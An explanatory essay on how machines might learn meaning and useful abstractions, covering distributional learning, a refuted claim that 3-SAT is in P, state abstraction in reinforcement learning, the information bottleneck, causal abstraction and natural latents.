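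*From Novel Combinations to Informative Absence* (2026) distinguishes three conditions for an expression to appear. The language must permit it, someone must have occasion to express that meaning, and the speaker must choose those words over others. An expression could be absent because any of these conditions was not met, and a list of sentences does not show which. For example, few people may want to say that a bad man is kind, and most of those who do would probably say "but he can be kind".

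Children face a version of this problem when they learn that "goed" isn't a word. *A Theory of Language Learning* (2021) asks how much evidence six months without hearing "goed" provides, and how often adults might have said it in that time. A child who took silence as proof would unlearn many rare words. The paper proposes counting evidence against "goed" only when the child hears "went" where "goed" would have expressed the same meaning.

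A machine needs some rule for these cases. The language-learning system in *Bootstrapping Structure into Language* counts a sentence as valid only if it occurs in the collection of texts. This rule is simple, but it excludes nearly everything that people could say. The opposite extreme is to assume that expressions which share one context share every context. *Distributional Learning of Context-Free Languages under Fixed Finite-Semigroup Typing* (2014) formally defines languages for which this is true. In such a language, the machine could swap "good" and "bad" everywhere because both fit the gap in "He is a ... man".

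A better rule is to choose the description that makes the texts shortest to encode, as the minimum description length test does. *Language learning from positive evidence, reconsidered* (2013) reviews formal results showing that a learner who does this can succeed without anyone pointing out errors. The rule would also favor replacing the machine's lists with classes.

With enough text and the right assumptions about speakers, a machine could learn a surprising amount from which sentences follow which. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, prove that entailment can be learned this way. One sentence entails another when the first can't be true unless the second is. They begin with an artificial speaker who picks true sentences at random. One sentence entails another if and only if this speaker, after saying the first,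 is just as likely to say the second as to repeat the first.

Suppose the speaker is equally likely to own zero, one, two or three cats, and can say "I own at least two cats", say "I own a cat" or stop talking. After "I own at least two cats", the speaker repeats it a third of the time and says "I own a cat" equally often, because anyone with two cats has a cat. After "I own a cat", the speaker repeats it about 40% of the time but says "I own at least two cats" only about 19% of the time, because some speakers who say it have only one cat. The machine could recover the relation between the sentences from these frequencies without seeing a cat.

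Real speakers try to be informative and brief, so the proof also covers speakers of that kind. For them, a sentence x entails a sentence y if and only if

p(xy) / p(x$) = p(yy) / p(y$),

where p(xy) is the probability that a text starts with x followed by y, and p(x$) is the probability that x is the whole text. The equation holds when saying y after x is as redundant as saying y twice. Estimating these probabilities by counting is hopeless except for very short sentences. Four-word sentences need about 10¹⁰ sentences of text, roughly what OpenAI used to train GPT-3, and ten-word sentences need about 10¹⁷. "He is a good man" has five words and "He is very kind and generous" has six.

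Language models can estimate the probability of sentences they have never seen, so Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, tried the test on real models. On general collections of sentence pairs, it detected entailment well above chance, but in the wrong direction. The theory predicts that speakers will avoid saying what they have already implied, which should make entailed sentences less likely to come next. They were more likely, because people repeat themselves, often to explain. In samples from books, Wikipedia, news and reviews, between 0.24% and 1.88% of sentences were entailed by the five before them. If speakers avoided redundancy, the share would be well under 0.01%.

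A machine can extract meaning from sequences of sentences only if it has a roughly correct account of how people talk. Sánchez Guinea makes an assumption about how people talk by leaving out irony, and the example depends on that assumption.

### Positions and meanings

Suppose a kitchen robot has the same two sequences as the robot that opens locks, but φ₁ chops, φ₂ fries, φ₃ peels and φ₄ boils. Sequence A now makes fried onions, and sequence B makes boiled potatoes. The abstraction of chopping is the same as the abstraction of twisting, because both satisfy C₁ to C₄. The list describes a position in a structure and doesn't mention locks or onions.

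A defender could answer that this happens only because the example is small. With thousands of operations, chopping and twisting would occupy quite different positions. That is probably true, but a unique position for chopping would not explain what connects that position to chopping.

Some people think nothing more is required, at least for language. *Language Models Model Language* (2025) defends the linguist Witold Mańczak's view that most words get their meaning from relations to other words. A few words have to be taken as self-evident, or the definitions would be circular. These words are very close to Sánchez Guinea's primitive information. *The distributional hypothesis* (Sahlgren, 2008) also argues that representations built from contexts can be complete accounts of linguistic meaning, but the argument starts from structuralist assumptions about meaning, and anyone who rejects these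 can reject the conclusion.

*Theoretical foundations and limits of word embeddings* (2021) presents a case against them. A person can learn to use "recession" alongside "money" and "finance", but can also take it to refer to a particular historical event and recognise that event in a chart of stock prices. Harris thought that language and meaning were closely connected but denied that their structures matched one to one, since borrowing, sound changes and forgotten metaphors can give a single word unrelated meanings.

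Adding pictures and sounds to the texts wouldn't settle the matter. Representations learned from different languages and media share a good deal of structure, but *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) points out that this shared structure includes unicorns, dragons and Sherlock Holmes. So shared structure alone can't show that a representation has captured something real.

The robot has one advantage over a machine that only reads, because its φ₁ is connected to a motor. It can twist something and detect what happens, like the agent that slides a pencil over paper. In a machine that only reads, the operation that corresponds to "good" only recognises the word. The symbol grounding problem is the question of whether symbols must be connected to the world in some such way to be about anything.

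Even the robot's lists may seem too ordinary to count as understanding. Any good code editor can show every place where a program uses a given function, so it has the information in C₁ to C₄, yet nobody supposes that it understands the function. Sánchez Guinea's best answer is that the editor only displays this information, while an abstractional machine uses it. The machine is worse at finding a word for "He is a ... man" without its list, so the list is meaningful information for that purpose, even if it contains only structure. But this is a low standard, and it applies only because somebody gave the machine that task.

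### Learning from a bad start

Suppose one of the machine's first texts is sarcastic, and "He is very kind and generous" follows "He is a bad man". "Bad" now has the same link as "good", so the machine can no longer use that link to tell them apart. Reading more texts won't help, because the concept records only that something has occurred at least once.

The consistency check doesn't help if the system only records which words occur in which sentences, because such records can never contradict each other. The check would matter only if the machine also recorded exclusions, such as "a sentence about a bad man never comes before one about kindness". But then the check could preserve mistakes. Suppose the machine recorded that exclusion after reading a hundred texts, and the next was a novel about a gangster who is good to his neighbours. A machine that admits only consistent additions would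 have to reject the novel and keep the mistake. If it had read the novel first, it would never have recorded the exclusion, so the system it built would depend on the order in which it read the texts.

People can drop a belief when they meet a counterexample. An apprentice locksmith who has seen only padlocks with keys may believe that every padlock has a keyhole, and will drop that belief after seeing a combination padlock. Sánchez Guinea says that a system of abstractions adapts as well as grows, but describes no step for removing an abstraction.

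It wouldn't be hard to give the machine a way to handle misleading texts. It could count how often each link occurs, as Harris's frequencies suggest, so that one sarcastic text would matter little among thousands. It could also record which texts led to each conclusion and withdraw the conclusion if those texts turn out to be unrepresentative. Either change gives up the guarantee that abstractions from different stages never contradict each other, so the machine would need a way to decide which of two conflicting abstractions to keep.

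## What happened when the account was used to solve a logic problem?

In 2015, Sánchez Guinea applied the abstractional machine to 3-SAT, one of the most studied problems in computer science and a much harder task than finding a substitute for "good". 3-SAT is a fairer test than ordinary language in one respect, because a formula's meaning doesn't depend on tone and every answer is either right or wrong.

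### Three alternatives at a time

3-SAT can be pictured as a door with a row of switches beside it, each either up or down. The door opens only if the switches satisfy every rule on a list, and each rule offers three alternatives, such as "switch 1 is up, or switch 2 is down, or switch 3 is up". The problem is to determine whether any setting of the switches opens the door. In logical notation, the switches are variables, true for up and false for down. A variable x or its negation ¬x is a literal, and each rule is a clause made of three literals joined by ∨, which means "or". With x, y and z standing for switches 1, 2 and 3, the example rule becomes (x ∨ ¬y ∨ z).

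You can easily check a proposed setting by going down the list, but finding one that works can be hard, because every extra switch doubles the number of settings. With 100 switches there are about 1.3 × 10³⁰, and a computer that tried a billion every second would need about 40 trillion years to try them all. Programs called SAT solvers avoid most of this work on many large formulas, but nobody has proved that any of them is fast on every formula.

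Many problems seem hard to solve, but their solutions are easy to check. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) gives the example of a Sudoku puzzle, which can take ages to solve but seconds to check. Computer scientists count a method as fast if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that for a problem with n parts, the time grows no faster than nᵏ for some fixed number k. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, and NP is the class whose solutions it can check in polynomial time.

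A computer can translate any other problem in NP into 3-SAT in polynomial time. For a Sudoku, for example, the variables would stand for statements such as "this square contains a 7", and the clauses would express the rules of the puzzle. A polynomial-time method for 3-SAT would therefore solve every problem in NP in polynomial time, and P would equal NP.

Whether P equals NP is still an open question, as Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reported on 3 December 2026. Most computer scientists expect that it does not. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, put his confidence that P and NP differ at 96%. He had recently lowered it from 97% to 95%, then raised it by a point when Anthropic and OpenAI proved an algebraic analogue of the conjecture.

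He had lowered it because of a discovery about 3-SAT. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that the time needed to solve 3-SAT must grow exponentially with the number of variables, n. *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) refuted it with a method whose running time is 2 raised to a power that grows more slowly than n. Such a running time need not be polynomial. For example, 2 to the power √n grows more slowly than 2ⁿ but eventually overtakes every polynomial.

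The discovery doesn't help anyone solve real formulas either. OpenAI announced its own refutation of the hypothesis in the same month, and Szeider worked out in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that its algorithm is just an exhaustive search on any formula with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. No computer could store a formula large enough for the algorithm to do better.

### An understanding of a formula

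Sánchez Guinea's claim was far stronger than either of these results. The early version of *Understanding SAT is in P* argues that an abstractional machine can solve 3-SAT in time that grows with the square of the formula's size. It concludes that P = NP, because an ordinary computer can do whatever an abstractional machine does. A formula with 100 variables and 400 clauses would then take a modest multiple of 160,000 steps.

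By the fourth version, in September 2016, three algorithms had replaced the abstractional machine, but the paper still described them using the machine's vocabulary. An "understanding" here marks each literal as true, false or free. The concept of a literal in a clause is the state of the other two literals. If ¬y is false and z is free, the concept of x in (x ∨ ¬y ∨ z) is {false, free}. This is the gap-filling type of computable concept, with x filling the gap in (_ ∨ ¬y ∨ z).

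If a concept contains "true", one of the other literals already satisfies the clause. If it doesn't, the clause depends on the literal in the gap. The marks follow from this:

- A literal is true if some clause depends on it and none depends on its negation.
- It is false if some clause depends on its negation and none depends on it.
- It is free if no clause depends on either.

If one clause depends on x and another on ¬x, there is a contradiction and the understanding is undefined.

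Every literal marked true therefore has a reason to be true. Marking all three literals of a single clause as true would satisfy the clause, but it wouldn't be an understanding, because the clause wouldn't depend on any one of them. Sánchez Guinea describes an understanding as a satisfying assignment "explained by the contexts of the literals", and thinks these contexts let the algorithm build the assignment without searching.

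The algorithm adds clauses one at a time. Suppose every variable is free and the first clause is (x ∨ y ∨ z). If the algorithm starts with x, the concept of x is {free, free}. The clause therefore depends on x, so x becomes true. The concept of y is now {true, free}, so y stays free, and so does z.

Suppose the next clause is (¬x ∨ y ∨ w). Since x is true, ¬x is false, and the algorithm considers the other literals first. The concept of y in this clause is {false, free}, so y becomes true. But y also satisfies the first clause, so the two clauses no longer depend on x or ¬x, and x becomes free again. The algorithm has satisfied both clauses by following the contexts, without trying out any assignments.

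A conflict arises when all three literals in a new clause are already false. The algorithm then calls a repair step, which tries to rearrange the marks so that one of the three becomes free while the earlier clauses stay satisfied. To free a literal x, the repair step goes through the clauses that depend on ¬x and tries to make another literal in each true. If that other literal is false, the step must first free it in the same way. If the repair step can't free any of the three, the algorithm reports that the formula has no satisfying assignment.

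### Thirteen clauses

In *A Refutation of Guinea's "Understanding SAT is in P"*, Abascal and Maimon (2018) found a formula on which Guinea's report is wrong. They rewrote the ambiguous parts of the algorithms more precisely, and they tested the main algorithm on the assumption that the repair step worked as intended.

Their formula has thirteen clauses and nine variables. The first four clauses involve only x, a and b. If x is free, it can't be what satisfies any of them, so a and b have to do all the work:

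| Clause | What is left if x is free | Setting that this excludes |
|---|---|---|
| x ∨ a ∨ b | a ∨ b | a false, b false |
| x ∨ ¬a ∨ b | ¬a ∨ b | a true, b false |
| ¬x ∨ a ∨ ¬b | a ∨ ¬b | a false, b true |
| ¬x ∨ ¬a ∨ ¬b | ¬a ∨ ¬b | a true, b true |

The four clauses exclude every setting of a and b, so x can never be free. They require x to be the opposite of b because, whatever a is, the first two clauses both hold only if at least one of x and b is true, and the last two both hold only if at least one is false.

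The next four clauses do the same with y, c and d, so that y is the opposite of d. Four more do the same with z, e and f, so that z is the opposite of f. The thirteenth clause is (x ∨ y ∨ z).

Suppose the algorithm considers b first when it processes the first clause. It makes b true, which also satisfies the second clause. The third and fourth clauses then depend on ¬x, so x becomes false. If the same happens with d and f, the algorithm satisfies all twelve clauses with x, y and z false.

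The algorithm then reaches (x ∨ y ∨ z), where all three literals are false, and calls the repair step, which looks for a way to free x, y or z and correctly finds none. The algorithm therefore rejects the formula.

But the formula is easy to satisfy. Making x true and b false, with the other variables unchanged, satisfies all thirteen clauses. Of the 512 possible assignments, 56 satisfy the formula, so setting the nine variables by coin toss would succeed about one time in nine.

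The mistake comes from a step in Sánchez Guinea's proof that the algorithm is correct. If a formula has a satisfying assignment, that assignment makes at least one literal in the new clause true. The proof concludes that the repair step can therefore make one of the clause's literals *free*, which doesn't follow. In the example, x can be true or false, but the first four clauses always depend on its value.

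To fix this, the repair step could look for a way to make one of the three literals true instead. To do that in general, it would have to find out whether the earlier clauses have a satisfying assignment in which x is true. That is a satisfiability problem of the same kind and may be almost as large as the original, so the algorithm would already need a fast method for 3-SAT to carry out this step quickly.

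### A repair that undoes itself

The repair step doesn't always work as intended either. Abascal and Maimon's other example has eight clauses, four of which force a to be true. Two more are (¬x ∨ y ∨ ¬a) and (¬x ∨ ¬y ∨ ¬a). Since a is true, these two would require y to be both true and false if x were true. So x has to be false, and no rearrangement could allow it to be true. The last two clauses, (d ∨ y ∨ e) and (¬d ∨ ¬y ∨ ¬e), allow y to be either true or false.

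Suppose y is true and the repair step is run to free x. At first, only (¬x ∨ ¬y ∨ ¬a) depends on ¬x, so the repair step makes y false, which satisfies that clause without ¬x. But now (¬x ∨ y ∨ ¬a) depends on ¬x, so the repair step makes y true again, and the first clause depends on ¬x once more. The procedure considers each concept only once and has now considered both, so it stops and reports success, even though x is no freer than it was at the start.

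If the procedure could consider a concept more than once, it could switch y back and forth forever. Sánchez Guinea also could not drop the rule against reconsidering concepts and keep the rest, because the running-time estimate relies on it. The number of repairs stays below a multiple of the number of clauses only if the procedure never has to return to a clause.

### Local reasons and the whole formula

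The algorithm wrongly rejects the thirteen-clause formula even though all its concepts are accurate and consistent with each other. Each concept correctly describes the other two literals in its clause, and the marks satisfy all twelve clauses processed up to that point.

The reasons for the two marks are circular. The algorithm makes x false because the third clause depends on ¬x, which it does only because b is true. The algorithm keeps b true because the first clause depends on b, which it does only because x is false. If x were true and b false, those marks would support each other just as well. The contexts show how the marks fit together, but they provide no basis for choosing this pair over the opposite pair, which the thirteenth clause requires in at least one of the three groups.

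This counts against the abstractional machine. The early version presents 3-SAT as a first step towards showing how far such machines can go, and leaves for later the problems that Alan Turing proved no mechanical procedure can solve. But an abstractional machine is a kind of computer program, so it can't compute anything that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can't. Good abstractions could still make it faster at particular problems, but nobody has shown that they do for 3-SAT.

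This result doesn't refute the two definitions of understanding, because neither implies that an agent who understands something can quickly answer every question about it. A locksmith can know exactly how a combination padlock works and still be unable to deduce the four digits its owner chose. Abascal and Maimon show only that this algorithm doesn't solve 3-SAT. They don't discuss what understanding is or show that 3-SAT lies outside P. The definitions do lose possible support, since a working algorithm would have been very strong evidence that a machine gains something by building its own abstractions.

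The system definition helps to explain what went wrong. By that definition, the algorithm understood this formula poorly because it lacked the abstraction that relates x to b. The two variables must have opposite values, but this follows only from four clauses taken together, and the algorithm's concepts cover one clause at a time. A person who notices the relation can ignore a, whose value makes no difference, and satisfy the thirteenth clause by flipping x and b together. Adding a rule for spotting opposites would fix this example, but in other formulas the important relation might involve seven variables and forty clauses, and nobody knows a polynomial-time way to find every relation that matters.

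## How does a purpose decide which details can be ignored?

Someone can ignore the variable a if they only want to satisfy the thirteen-clause formula, but not if they want to list all 56 satisfying assignments. Whether a detail matters therefore depends on the purpose, and a smaller example shows exactly when it can be ignored.

Suppose a hall has three switches, each up or down. The first controls the porch lamp and the second controls the cellar lamp. All three also control the stair lamp, which is on whenever an odd number of them are up. An agent can see the switches but not the lamps, and has to say which lamps are on.

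| First switch | Second switch | Third switch | Porch | Cellar | Stair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| down | down | down | off | off | off |
| down | down | up | off | off | on |
| down | up | down | off | on | on |
| down | up | up | off | on | off |
| up | down | down | on | off | on |
| up | down | up | on | off | off |
| up | up | down | on | on | off |
| up | up | up | on | on | on |

Each lamp divides the eight states into two groups of four, one for each answer. An abstraction serves a purpose if it never puts two states that call for different actions into the same group. For the porch lamp, the agent needs only two groups and can ignore two of the switches. For the porch and cellar lamps together, it needs four groups. *A Structural Theory of Cognitive Representation and Problem Solving* calls each such division a context, and the division formed by overlaying several contexts their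 common refinement. Adding the stair lamp splits each of the four groups in two, so an agent that has to give answers about all three lamps needs all eight groups and can't ignore any of the switches.

Suppose the agent has learned to answer for the porch and the cellar, remembers only the first two switches, and now has to say whether the stair lamp is on. Each of its four groups contains one state in which the stair lamp is on and one in which it is off. If the states are equally likely, the agent will be right only half the time. Although it remembers two of the three switches, it does no better than an agent that remembers nothing.

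The agent can serve some other new purposes with the groups it already has. For example, it can tell whether the porch and cellar lamps are both on, or whether exactly one of them is. There are 2⁸ = 256 ways to assign "yes" or "no" to the eight states, and each is a possible yes-or-no question about the switches. The agent's four groups are enough to answer 2⁴ = 16 of these questions.

Purposes connect the two definitions of understanding. A purpose determines which states an agent has to tell apart, and information is meaningful for that purpose if it helps the agent do so. An agent with several purposes needs several ways of dividing up the states, and their overlaps link them into a system.

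Telling the right states apart isn't always enough, because an agent may remember the positions of all three switches without knowing how the stair lamp depends on them. *A Structural Theory of Cognitive Representation and Problem Solving* illustrates this with a deliberately weak problem solver. Given examples that belong to a class and examples that don't, it looks for a set of features that all the members share and no non-member has in full. For the porch lamp, it would find the position of the first switch. For the stair lamp, this search would fail even with all eight states as examples, because the four states in which the lamp is on have no switch position in common. The solver would have to build a new test out of simpler ones, such as checking whether the first two switches match and then comparing the answer with the third.

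The examples may also fail to show which details matter. If the first and third switches happen to match in every example, either could be the one that controls the porch lamp. The solver then picks whichever comes first in a fixed order and may be wrong.

### When one decision leads to another

The switches require a single answer, but most purposes take a series of actions. Researchers usually study these cases in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards which actions to take. The standard model, a Markov decision process, consists of states, actions and, for each action in each state, the reward and the probability of each next state. A state abstraction assigns every state to a group, and the agent sees only the group.

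*A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the example of a wide hallway with an exit at the far end. A hallway 10 squares wide and 50 long has 500 positions. But an agent that only wants to get out doesn't need to know how far left or right it is, so it can treat each row of 10 squares as one group and keep track of only 50 groups.

When one decision leads to another, grouping states by their best action can lead an agent to choose badly. Suppose a path forks. The left branch leads to a shed with £10 and the right branch to a shed with £2, and there is another £1 lying on the right branch. In both sheds the best action is to pick up the money, so an agent that groups states by their best action may treat the sheds as one. It learns that "the shed" is worth £6 on average. Going right looks worth £7 and going left £6, so it goes right and ends up with £3 instead of £10.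 The agent could still go left and pick up the money, but it can't work out from the merged groups that this is the best plan.

The agent therefore also has to keep track of how much is at stake. Researchers distinguish five main types of state abstraction by what the states in a group must have in common:

| What states in the same group share | Does planning with the groups give a best plan? |
|---|---|
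| The immediate reward of each action, and its chance of leading to each group | Yes |
| The long-run value of each action under every policy, or rule for choosing actions | Yes |
| The long-run value of each action if the agent acts as well as possible afterwards | Yes |
| The best action and its long-run value | Yes |
| The best action only | Not always |

The types are ordered from most to least detailed, and an abstraction that meets the condition for one type is supposed to meet the conditions for all the later ones. *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* (2025) gives an exception. Suppose someone in the hallway walks towards the exit when on the left side but stands still when on the right. Two squares at the same distance from the exit, one on each side, have different values under this policy, even though they offer the same rewards and the same ways forward. Having the same rewards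 and ways forward therefore guarantees the same value only under policies that don't depend on the ignored detail.

Walsh, Li and Littman show in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* how much the choice of abstraction type can matter. Their agent moves around a grid, and can also change a colour or advance a counter. Neither ever helps, but the penalty for changing the colour depends on the current colour. An abstraction that preserves the value of every action therefore has to include the colour. One that preserves only the best action and its value can drop the colour and the counter and keep the agent's position. One that preserves only the best action also drops one of the position's two coordinates, and using it produces a worse plan.

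An agent can save more memory by grouping states whose values are merely close. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* gives a limit on the loss. If the values in a group differ by at most ε, the agent loses at most

2εR / (1 − γ)²,

where R is the largest possible reward at one step and γ is the fraction of its value that a reward keeps for each step of delay. With R = 1 and γ = 0.9, the most an agent could ever earn is 10. A tolerance of 0.01 then allows a loss of up to 2, because small errors can add up over many decisions. Closeness also doesn't divide states into neat groups. State A can be close enough to B, and B to C, when A is too far from C.

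Under most of these definitions, the agent generally has to work out the long-run values of states to find out which states share them. That means solving the problem that the abstraction was supposed to make easier. Walsh and colleagues accept this extra work because the agent can reuse the abstraction in later tasks.

### Relevant to what?

Outside reinforcement learning, the best-known way to decide which details to keep is the information bottleneck. *The information bottleneck method* (Tishby, Pereira and Bialek, 1999) proposed it as a measure of "meaningful" or "relevant" information. The method uses a signal X, such as a recording of speech, and a second variable Y that determines what is relevant. If Y is the words spoken, a transcript preserves everything relevant and takes far less space than the recording. If Y is the speaker's identity, the transcript leaves out most of the relevant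 information.

The method looks for a compressed version of the signal, T, that makes this quantity as small as possible:

I(T;X) − β I(T;Y).

The first term is the number of bits that T keeps about the signal, and the second is the number it keeps about what is relevant. The number β sets the exchange rate between them. When β is zero, the best T puts everything in one group. As β grows, T becomes more detailed. For the switches, where the states are equally likely, the bits are easy to count:

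| What the agent keeps | Bits about the switches | Bits about the porch lamp | Bits about the stair lamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First switch | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| First two switches | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Whether the number up is odd | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| All three switches | 3 | 1 | 1 |

If the porch lamp is what matters and β is 2, keeping the first switch gives 1 − 2 = −1, the lowest result. If the stair lamp is what matters, keeping the first two switches gives 2 − 0 = 2, which is worse than the 0 from keeping nothing. The formula correctly penalizes keeping those two bits, because they carry no information about the stair lamp.

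The bottleneck is close to Kolchinsky and Wolpert's partial scrambling, which also looks for the fewest bits that preserve something important. But they measure what is preserved by its effect on the agent, while the bottleneck measures it in bits, and the number of bits can be a poor measure of importance. Suppose the agent has to report on a porch lamp and on a fire alarm that goes off one time in a million. Reporting whether the lamp is on takes 1 bit, but reporting whether the alarm is ringing takes only about 0.00002 bits on average. A compressed signal could leave out the alarm and still contain more than 99.99% of the relevant information.

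The bottleneck method also can't be applied until someone chooses Y. That choice plays the role of the purpose, and Tishby and colleagues state explicitly that it determines which features of the signal are relevant.

### Watching and intervening

Suppose the family always flips the first and third switches together. Someone who only watches can tell from the third switch whether the porch lamp is on. But a visitor who flips only the third switch won't turn the lamp on. An abstraction that is good enough for prediction can fail an agent that wants to change something, and most purposes involve changing something.

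Theories of causal abstraction deal with this by comparing two models of the same thing, one detailed and one simplified, under interventions. An intervention sets part of a model to a chosen value, whatever would otherwise have determined it. There are two ways to find out what an intervention would do at the simplified level. One is to intervene in the detailed model, run it and then simplify the result. The other is to translate the intervention into the terms of the simplified model and run that. The simplified model is an abstraction of the detailed one if both ways always give the same answer. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, write the condition as

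τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i)),

where L is the detailed model, H is the simplified one, i is the intervention, ω translates interventions and τ translates results.

*Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) gives the example of a vote. The detailed model has 99 voters and two advertisements that a campaign can run. The simplified model replaces the voters with three groups of 33, such as older wealthy voters, and records only how many people in each group vote in favour and which side wins. If the advertisements affect everyone in a group in the same way, the two models agree on what happens when the campaign runs either advertisement or both. But the simplified model cannot represent a change to one particular voter's vote.

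This example works only because Beckers and Halpern specify which interventions are allowed, which they describe as the ones that people care about for some reason. A campaign manager choosing between advertisements can ignore individual voters, but a volunteer deciding whose door to knock on can't. Beckers and Halpern also say that which differences are inessential "may well depend on the application".

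In the simplified vote, each group total corresponds to a separate set of voters. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) describes this arrangement, called constructive abstraction, as perhaps the standard case. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) explains that this requirement is useful because agreement under interventions alone doesn't show which part of the detailed model corresponds to which part of the simplified one.

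The stair lamp shows how the condition can hold for one purpose and fail for another. A model that records only whether the number of raised switches is odd or even is a good causal abstraction for the stair lamp, because every way of making the number odd turns the lamp on. The model is no longer a good causal abstraction if it also has to include the porch lamp. Raising only the first switch lights the porch lamp, but raising only the third does not, even though both make the number odd.

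But the condition isn't enough to choose an abstraction, because some useless ones satisfy it. *Research agenda*, a proposal for finding abstractions of neural networks and other computations, points out that a full copy of a computation passes a similar test, and so does an abstraction that puts every state into one group. The copy passes because it keeps every detail, and the single group passes because it makes no distinctions and so never makes a wrong prediction. To exclude both, the proposal requires an abstraction to be as simple as possible and to help predict the aspects of the output that someone cares about.

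Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the translation between models can be as complicated as you like, any neural network can be mapped to any algorithm under reasonable assumptions. These include that the network gives the same answers as the algorithm and is large enough to contain it. So a complicated enough translation could make a network that had only memorised the eight states appear to use the rule about odd and even numbers.

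Geiger and colleagues accept that such a network implements the algorithm, but not that the algorithm explains much about it. They argue that a good explanation suits the goals of whoever wants it, and that people nearly always want to know what a system will do in cases they haven't seen. A far-fetched translation is unlikely to help them predict that. This seems right, but it means that purposes determine which translations are worth considering, as well as which details the simplified model can leave out.

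### Patterns in the world

On this account, abstractions depend heavily on what somebody wants, but people with very different purposes divide up the world in much the same way. A locksmith, a burglar and an insurance company all distinguish steel from brass and locked from unlocked. Perhaps some abstractions are useful for many purposes because the world has that structure whatever anyone wants.

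The philosopher Daniel Dennett defended a view of this kind, which he called "real patterns". As Freeborn states it, a pattern in some data is real if a finite description of it compresses the data better than a plain list does and also supports predictions materially better than chance. The first condition is the description-length test that separates rules from lists, and neither condition refers to a purpose.

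This makes patterns objective, but a real pattern may be useless for a particular purpose. If a factory numbers its padlocks in order, the serial numbers form a real pattern, since a short rule generates them and predicts the next one, but they don't help anyone open a padlock. Random combinations form no pattern, but the clerk needs them to open the padlocks.

The natural abstraction hypothesis, associated with the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth, makes the stronger claim that different agents will tend to arrive at the same abstractions because of how the world is organised. *Natural Latents* (2025) expresses this idea mathematically. A natural latent is a variable that meets two conditions, at least approximately. First, once you know the variable, learning about one of the parts of the world it concerns doesn't help you predict the others. Second, you can work out its value from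 different parts separately.

Suppose a factory occasionally gets a delivery of bad steel and uses it for a whole crate of padlocks. If one shackle in the crate snaps, the others are more likely to snap. But once you know that the steel is bad, you learn nothing new about the rest from another broken shackle. You can find out that the steel is bad by testing any reasonably sized handful of padlocks from the crate. The quality of the steel is therefore approximately a natural latent, and it matters to the locksmith, the burglar and the insurance company for different reasons.

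*Natural Latents* proves that these conditions are both necessary and sufficient for a certain guarantee that one agent's concepts will translate into another's. It also argues that agents will tend to use natural latents. An agent with limited capacity that has to predict some things from others needs a compact summary of what connects them, and the natural latent is the smallest such summary. An agent that can't rely on any single observation will prefer something it can recover from many. These are good reasons, but the paper offers them as intuitive expectations, not as part of the proof.

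Experiments provide some support. Psychologists have long used a task in which a person or animal sees two pairs of objects and has to decide whether both pairs match or both differ. The obvious method is to judge each pair and then compare the two judgements. Geiger and colleagues describe a neural network that learned this task by ordinary training, without anyone building the method in. Researchers found the two judgements inside the network by applying a simple rotation to its internal values. They couldn't find them by looking directly at groups of artificial neurons.

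This shows that a trained network can arrive at the same intermediate steps as the people who study it. It is weaker evidence about the world in general, because the task has that structure. By contrast, Freeborn finds that what neural networks learn often doesn't match the natural variables of the thing they model, and that their competence tends to consist of many locally reliable pieces instead of a few general principles. When different systems do agree, the reason may be that they learned from the same human texts and pictures, which would also explain why they share a representation of unicorns.

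The switches raise another problem for the hypothesis. If the panel of switches is one part of the world and the stair lamp is another, then whether an odd number of switches are up is a natural latent. It captures all the information the panel and the lamp share, and you can work it out from either. But if each switch is a separate part, it is no longer a natural latent, because you can't work it out from any one switch. It also doesn't make the switches independent, since once you know the number is odd, the first two switches determine the third. So which abstractions are natural depends on how someone divides the world into parts, and an agent's purposes may well influence that division.

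The most plausible view is that the world and an agent's purposes together decide which details can be ignored. The world determines which abstractions allow compression and prediction, and it contains far more of them than any agent could use. The agent's purposes determine which of these it uses, and sometimes require details that belong to no wider pattern, such as a lock's random combination. Agents with different purposes still agree a good deal about which details matter, because some features, such as the quality of steel, affect many things that people care about.

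### When old abstractions serve a new purpose

For a single decision, a system of abstractions built for old purposes can serve a new one exactly when the new purpose never requires the agent to distinguish two states that the system has grouped together. This condition holds if the new purpose is to know whether the porch and cellar lamps are both on, but not if it is to know whether the stair lamp is on. When one decision leads to another, the system must also distinguish states that call for the same action but have different values, as the two sheds do.

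An agent usually can't check this in advance because it doesn't know its future purposes. Walsh and colleagues propose that the agent cautiously keep every feature that was relevant to any old task. If it has seen enough old tasks and new ones come from the same source, it will rarely lack a feature it needs. *State Abstractions for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning* develops abstractions with a similar guarantee for a whole distribution of tasks.

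An agent needs experience with many tasks to learn which details it can safely ignore. Suppose each task has an independent 5% chance of depending on a particular detail. After 20 tasks, there is still a 36% chance that the detail has never mattered and the agent has learned to ignore it. After 100 tasks, the chance is about 0.6%. The danger of wrongly ignoring a detail is greatest when it rarely matters but has serious consequences when it does, and when tasks come from a new source. For example, an agent asked only about the porch and cellar would be unprepared for a question about the stair lamp, however many questions it had answered.

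Structure in the world helps here, because a feature that has many effects is likely to have mattered to some earlier purpose. Suppose someone asks the locksmith which padlock would last longest on a boat. The locksmith may never have thought about boats, but has had to think about rust when mending padlocks, and rust is most of what matters at sea. But if a collector asks which padlock is worth the most, the answer may depend on a maker's mark that has never affected a repair, and the locksmith may be no better at answering than the clerk.

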